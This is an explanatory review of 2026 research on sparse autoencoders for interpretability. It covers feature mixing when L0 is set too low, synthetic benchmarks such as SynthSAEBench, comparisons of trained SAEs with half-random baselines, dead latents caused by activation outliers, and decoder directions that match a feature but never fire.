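An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) first tested this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. On average, two features were active, and one of the five was positively correlated with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the correlated feature. With negative correlations, those latents picked up a negative component of it instead.

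To see why, suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40 per cent. Both features have strength 1, and only one latent may fire. The correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that tilting the first latent towards feature 2 can lower the error to 0.15.

The dictionary that causes absorption, with one latent for feature 1 and one on the diagonal, does even better because a single latent reconstructs every input exactly. Tied weights don't prevent this when k = 1, because the diagonal latent activates more strongly when both features are present, and the limit on active latents sets the other one to zero. This may be another reason why tying the weights works less well outside the original toy model.

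The researchers also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than k active features. But the proof leaves out the decoder bias, so it predicts positive mixing even for independent features. Their trained SAEs showed no mixing for independent features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. The bias probably explains the difference, since it can represent a feature's average, as in the hedging experiment, so that mixing reduces the error only when features are correlated.

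In a larger test, with 50 features of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which would make the correct dictionary look worse. Setting the L0 too low did more damage than setting it too high. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully repair the SAE.

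Toy experiments can avoid this problem by setting k to the true number of active features, as Marks and colleagues did. For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 that gives the lowest average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If two latents for perpendicular features each contain a third feature with a weight of 0.3, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero. In the toy data, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The lowest average was still roughly at the true L0 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the space to 40 dimensions, too few for all 50 features to be perpendicular.

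They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. As an independent check, they tested the SAEs on over 100 tasks in which a classifier labels text from a few latents. The average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classification was best near 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use mix correlated features.

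The agreement between the two measures is better evidence against a very low L0 than for 200 as the right value. In one Gemma layer, the cosine was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out a clearly wrong L0. They also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. The measure depends on the true features being nearly perpendicular, but related concepts in a language model may have directions that really are similar. It also can't detect tiling, because it averages over more than 500 million pairs of latents, and a few dozen latents on one circle would hardly change the average.

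If the right L0 is also near 200 in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, 64 active latents are too few, so a k set too high would not explain the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found there.

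## Does accurate reconstruction mean that the true features were found?

When an SAE is allowed too few active latents, it can reconstruct correlated data better with directions that mix features than with the true feature directions. On synthetic data, researchers can detect this by comparing the decoder directions with the true features. The number of dimensions affects how much evidence a close match provides.

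### How close directions come by chance

If eight directions are evenly spaced in a plane, every possible feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the nearest one, whether or not the SAE has found the true features. With five directions, the similarity would still be above 0.8. A high cosine score on two-dimensional data therefore shows that the directions are spread out, but not that they match the true features.

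Chance matches are much weaker in higher dimensions. The cosine of two random unit vectors in D dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/D. *SynthSAEBench* gives the exact distribution of the squared cosine, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (D − 1)/2. The table, calculated from this distribution, shows how close the nearest of several random directions typically comes to a given feature.

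| Dimensions | Random directions | Cosine with the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.35 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.09 |

A cosine of 0.8 would therefore be unremarkable in eight dimensions, but practically impossible by chance in 100.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 random true features in 100 dimensions. Each input contained 20 of these features on average, with strengths near 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. Earlier toy studies typically had about two features per dimension, while this one had 32, which is closer to the number of latents per dimension in SAEs for language models.

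When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of the BatchTopK SAE's directions. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on how many directions can be active for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

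Wrong directions can explain so much because choosing 20 latents from 3,200 allows a lot of freedom in 100 dimensions. The nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so it alone accounts for about 12 per cent (0.35²) of the vector's squared length. A search that repeatedly adds the direction that best fits the remainder can soon account for most of the squared length.

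The encoder adds to the difficulty. If an SAE had the correct directions and also used them in its encoder, the features present would add noise with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 to every latent's reading, while each present feature would add about 1 to the reading of its own latent. The SAE selects only 20 latents, and with some 3,180 features absent, noise would push enough of the wrong latents into the selection that only about a third would be right. This estimate is not in the paper, but it suggests that the data are hard for an SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 200 random features of strength 1 would add noise of only about 0.3.

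In a second version, the most common feature appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. Given the chosen frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for just over half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. The TopK SAE therefore missed little of what typically appears in an input. It still missed most of the features, which matters if a researcher is looking for a rare one.

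### Half-random SAEs on language models

On language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that could learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training changes only the rest of the SAE.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
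- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while training sets the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained all of them on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table shows the average scores of BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma. In the classification tests, a simple classifier has to identify a topic, a language or a similar property from one or five latents, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes one fact the model has about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

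| SAE | Explained variance | Classification, one latent | Classification, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Like O'Neill and colleagues, they tested how well a language model's descriptions of the latents predict when those latents fire. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents still scored above 0.7.

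Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for classification and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. Even with only three training runs per SAE, the trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on classification from one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing.

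The baselines are also only partly random. The SAE with a frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder, and classification and the description test use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. The frozen directions in the table also followed the covariance of the model's activations, rather than being drawn evenly from all directions.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the region where the directions can move. But a direction doesn't have to reach a feature to represent much of it. If a latent starts out perpendicular to a feature, it can move to

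0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (feature direction)

This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, while the nearest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach 0.09. The SAE's explained variance rises from 0.43 to 0.79 when evenly drawn directions can move this far instead of staying fixed.

The frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for classification, because its encoder directions stay random throughout training. Its score of 0.64 shows that, among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with a topic. A trained SAE's 0.72 should therefore be compared with 0.64 as well as with 0.5.

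The editing test has a similar floor. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama, one baseline failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a classification score of 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. On that Llama layer and on layer 19 of Gemma, the test barely distinguishes any SAE from one that does nothing.

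The experiment shows that high scores on these measures don't prove that an SAE has found a model's features. It doesn't show that trained SAEs have failed to find them, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods rather than SAEs in general. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each measure.

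They conclude that TopK's large advantage over the other designs on the toy data is probably an artefact of the toy setting, because its frozen versions also came close to the trained one on Gemma. This inference is weaker than their others. By their own argument, these measures can't tell whether an SAE has found the true features, so the measures can't show that TopK's advantage disappears on a language model.

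### A larger synthetic benchmark

The features in that toy data were independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to include the dependencies they expect in language, at a larger scale. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, and 34 are present on average. The program generates each data point in four steps:

1. It draws a normally distributed number for each feature, with correlations between features. A feature is a candidate if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on how common the feature should be. The frequencies fall as a power of rank, from 0.4 to 0.0005.
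2. It draws a strength for each candidate, usually around 4 or 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of each parent can be present, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's.
4. It multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds them up, together with a constant vector.

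One feature's presence can help predict another's, unlike in the 2022 data of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. Most of this dependence comes from the hierarchy, because the first step produces only weak correlations. With the standard settings, the numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume that SAEs on language models also have fewer latents than features. They pair latents with features one to one and average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. They also use F1 scores to measure how well each latent detects its closest feature. Because the data are synthetic, they could train five SAEs for each setting, taking 15 to 20 minutes for each SAE.

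Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These SAEs select latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before selecting the next. This kind of search can reconstruct a vector from random directions.

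Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether crowding helps Matching Pursuit by changing the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, while the other designs explained less of the variance. A stronger encoder can narrow the amortisation gap, but this result shows that it can also use overlaps between features to reduce reconstruction error without learning the features.

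### Does reproducing known results validate the benchmark?

*SynthSAEBench* reproduces five results from language models. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but do well on other measures, and Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally. SAE latents classify less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which reached an F1 of 0.97 on the synthetic data. As L0 rises, latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but give more false alarms.

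Some of these agreements are weak evidence because very different data would probably produce them too. Almost any detector that fires more often misses less and gives more false alarms, and a classifier trained on the correct labels should beat one trained without them. Matryoshka SAEs also succeed partly because they were designed for hierarchical features, and two thirds of the benchmark's features belong to hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a deeper hierarchy but don't report a test without any hierarchy, which would show whether the Matryoshka SAEs' lead depends on it.

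The Matching Pursuit result is more informative because the weakness first appeared on language models, and the benchmark suggests a cause that researchers can control. A stronger validation would use the benchmark to predict a new result and then test that prediction on language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also describe the benchmark as a lower bound. All its features are single directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. This would follow if the synthetic data were easier than a language model's activations in every respect, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they can't determine the right settings. The benchmark also has no curved features, so it can't test tiling.

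The ranking of designs doesn't seem robust either. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark and found Matryoshka last instead of first. They scored the designs by mean max cosine similarity, with L0 set to 20 or 100.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Score, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Score, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
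| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The size of the SAEs may explain the contradiction. An SAE of the recommended size, 4,096 latents, has four true features per latent, and a latent midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. Such an SAE therefore cannot average 0.83 over all true features, so the SAEs that did were probably much larger. Matryoshka SAEs may have an advantage only when latents are scarce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used a modified training term that reduced the number of dead latents in their Matryoshka SAEs.

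In this table, the designs that reconstruct better also match the true features better, apart from a near tie at L0 = 100. In the original benchmark runs, the designs with the best and worst latents broke this pattern. So even on the same synthetic data, when two SAEs have the same L0, better reconstruction only sometimes indicates a better match to the true features.

### Large constant activations and dead latents

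Real activations often have a few dimensions with large values that hardly change from one input to the next. Most toy data also lack this property. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) connects it with dead latents, which never fire. With the same SAE settings, they found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure.

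Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension receives about +10 from it and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 receives about −10 and never fires. So the random starting weights determine which latents are dead before training begins.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with

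γ = ||μ|| / ||σ||

where μ is the average activation vector and σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Each latent's reading has a constant part, which comes from μ, and a part that varies with the input. Across randomly initialised latents, the constant part is typically γ times as large as the varying part. Over 100,000 inputs, the varying part seldom rises more than 4.26 standard deviations above its average. A latent whose constant part is further below zero than that will never fire, which gives

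share of dead latents = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share is close to zero at γ = 1, about 20 per cent at γ = 5 and 39 per cent at γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. It can't exceed 50 per cent, because half of the latents start with a positive constant part. In a TopK SAE, many of those die too, because the latents with the largest constant parts take all the places.

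A test of the formula used 100 true features in 50 dimensions, with five present at a time and a constant added to one dimension. The observed shares closely followed the predicted curve. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents whose readings were always negative at the start of training, and of 0.89 with the share that never entered the top k.

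These SAEs subtract a decoder bias b_d from the input, and training can revive the latents with negative readings only by moving b_d towards μ. This takes a very long time when γ is large. In the toy data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after two million steps. Starting b_d at the average activation fixes this. For γ = 40, it raised the mean max cosine similarity from 0.38 to 0.97. The chance level for 100 random directions in 50 dimensions is 0.35 (see the table of chance levels), so the uncorrected SAE had learned almost nothing about the features.

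The remedy also improved SAEs on ESM3, a protein model. An SAE with 2,048 latents and a centred start captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no centring captured 73. This is one of the better examples of a toy result carrying over to real networks, because Simon and colleagues derived a formula, checked it on data where they controlled the cause, and then tested it on many real layers. The remedy matters less for language models than for protein models, because they were able to train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they used for this test, though all of these models were small.

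In one layer of Evo1, a genomic model, 73 per cent of SAE latents were dead at the start even after centring. Four of the layer's 4,096 principal components account for 99 per cent of the variance, so only latents aligned with those four directions can activate. An SAE could therefore explain 99 per cent of the variance by reconstructing them and ignoring everything else.

### A matching direction that never fires

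Even an almost perfect cosine says nothing about when a latent fires, because it compares only decoder directions. Bal tested this in July 2026 on the toy network from the refinement test, which represents 22 features in eight dimensions. For each feature, the test has four steps:

1. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction.
2. Run 500 inputs that contain only this feature, and record how often the latent fires.
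3. Set the latent's activation to zero and compare the change in the network's output for this feature with the average change for the others.
4. On inputs without the feature, force the latent on and make the same comparison.

Bal first applied the test to two TopK SAEs with 128 latents, one with k = 4 and one with k = 13. In the second, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their feature. The paper's summary describes this as up to 77 per cent of the features that pass a cosine threshold of 0.90, but only one of those 17 matches passed that threshold.

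SAEs with k = 13 recovered 11 per cent of the features on average, which by this measure is no better than random directions. With 128 random directions in eight dimensions, about 11 per cent of features would have an absolute cosine above 0.90 with at least one of them. There was therefore little reason to expect the SAEs' matched latents to fire for the right features.

A second run, with repeatable training, gave clearer results. The SAE with k = 4 matched all 22 features above the threshold, and two of the matched latents never fired. The SAE with k = 13 now matched 18, and three never fired. Its increase from 11 per cent to about 82 per cent is far larger than the variation between the earlier runs, and the paper's only explanation is that training reached different weights.

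All five silent matches have the same cause. The toy network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and step 1 of the test ignores the sign. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998, and the SAE with k = 4 has a latent that points along feature 1. This latent fires whenever feature 1 is present and never for feature 8, because activations can't be negative. The test still assigns it to feature 8. Setting the latent to zero has no effect on feature 8, since the latent was already zero. Forcing the latent to a negative value raises feature 8's output, but the SAE can't produce a negative value itself.

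Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used a signed cosine, which would have rejected all five matches. The test also examines only one latent per feature, so it could miss another that points the right way but has a slightly smaller absolute cosine. The result therefore mainly shows that the sign matters. Absorption is stronger evidence for the general point, because a latent with the right direction and sign still fails to fire.

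Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2, with 83 concepts defined by short lists of prompts. The directions of these concepts are only estimates, so the threshold was a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts had a latent that passed, and one of those latents never fired. With so few cases, the true share of such latents that never fire could be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to 58 per cent.
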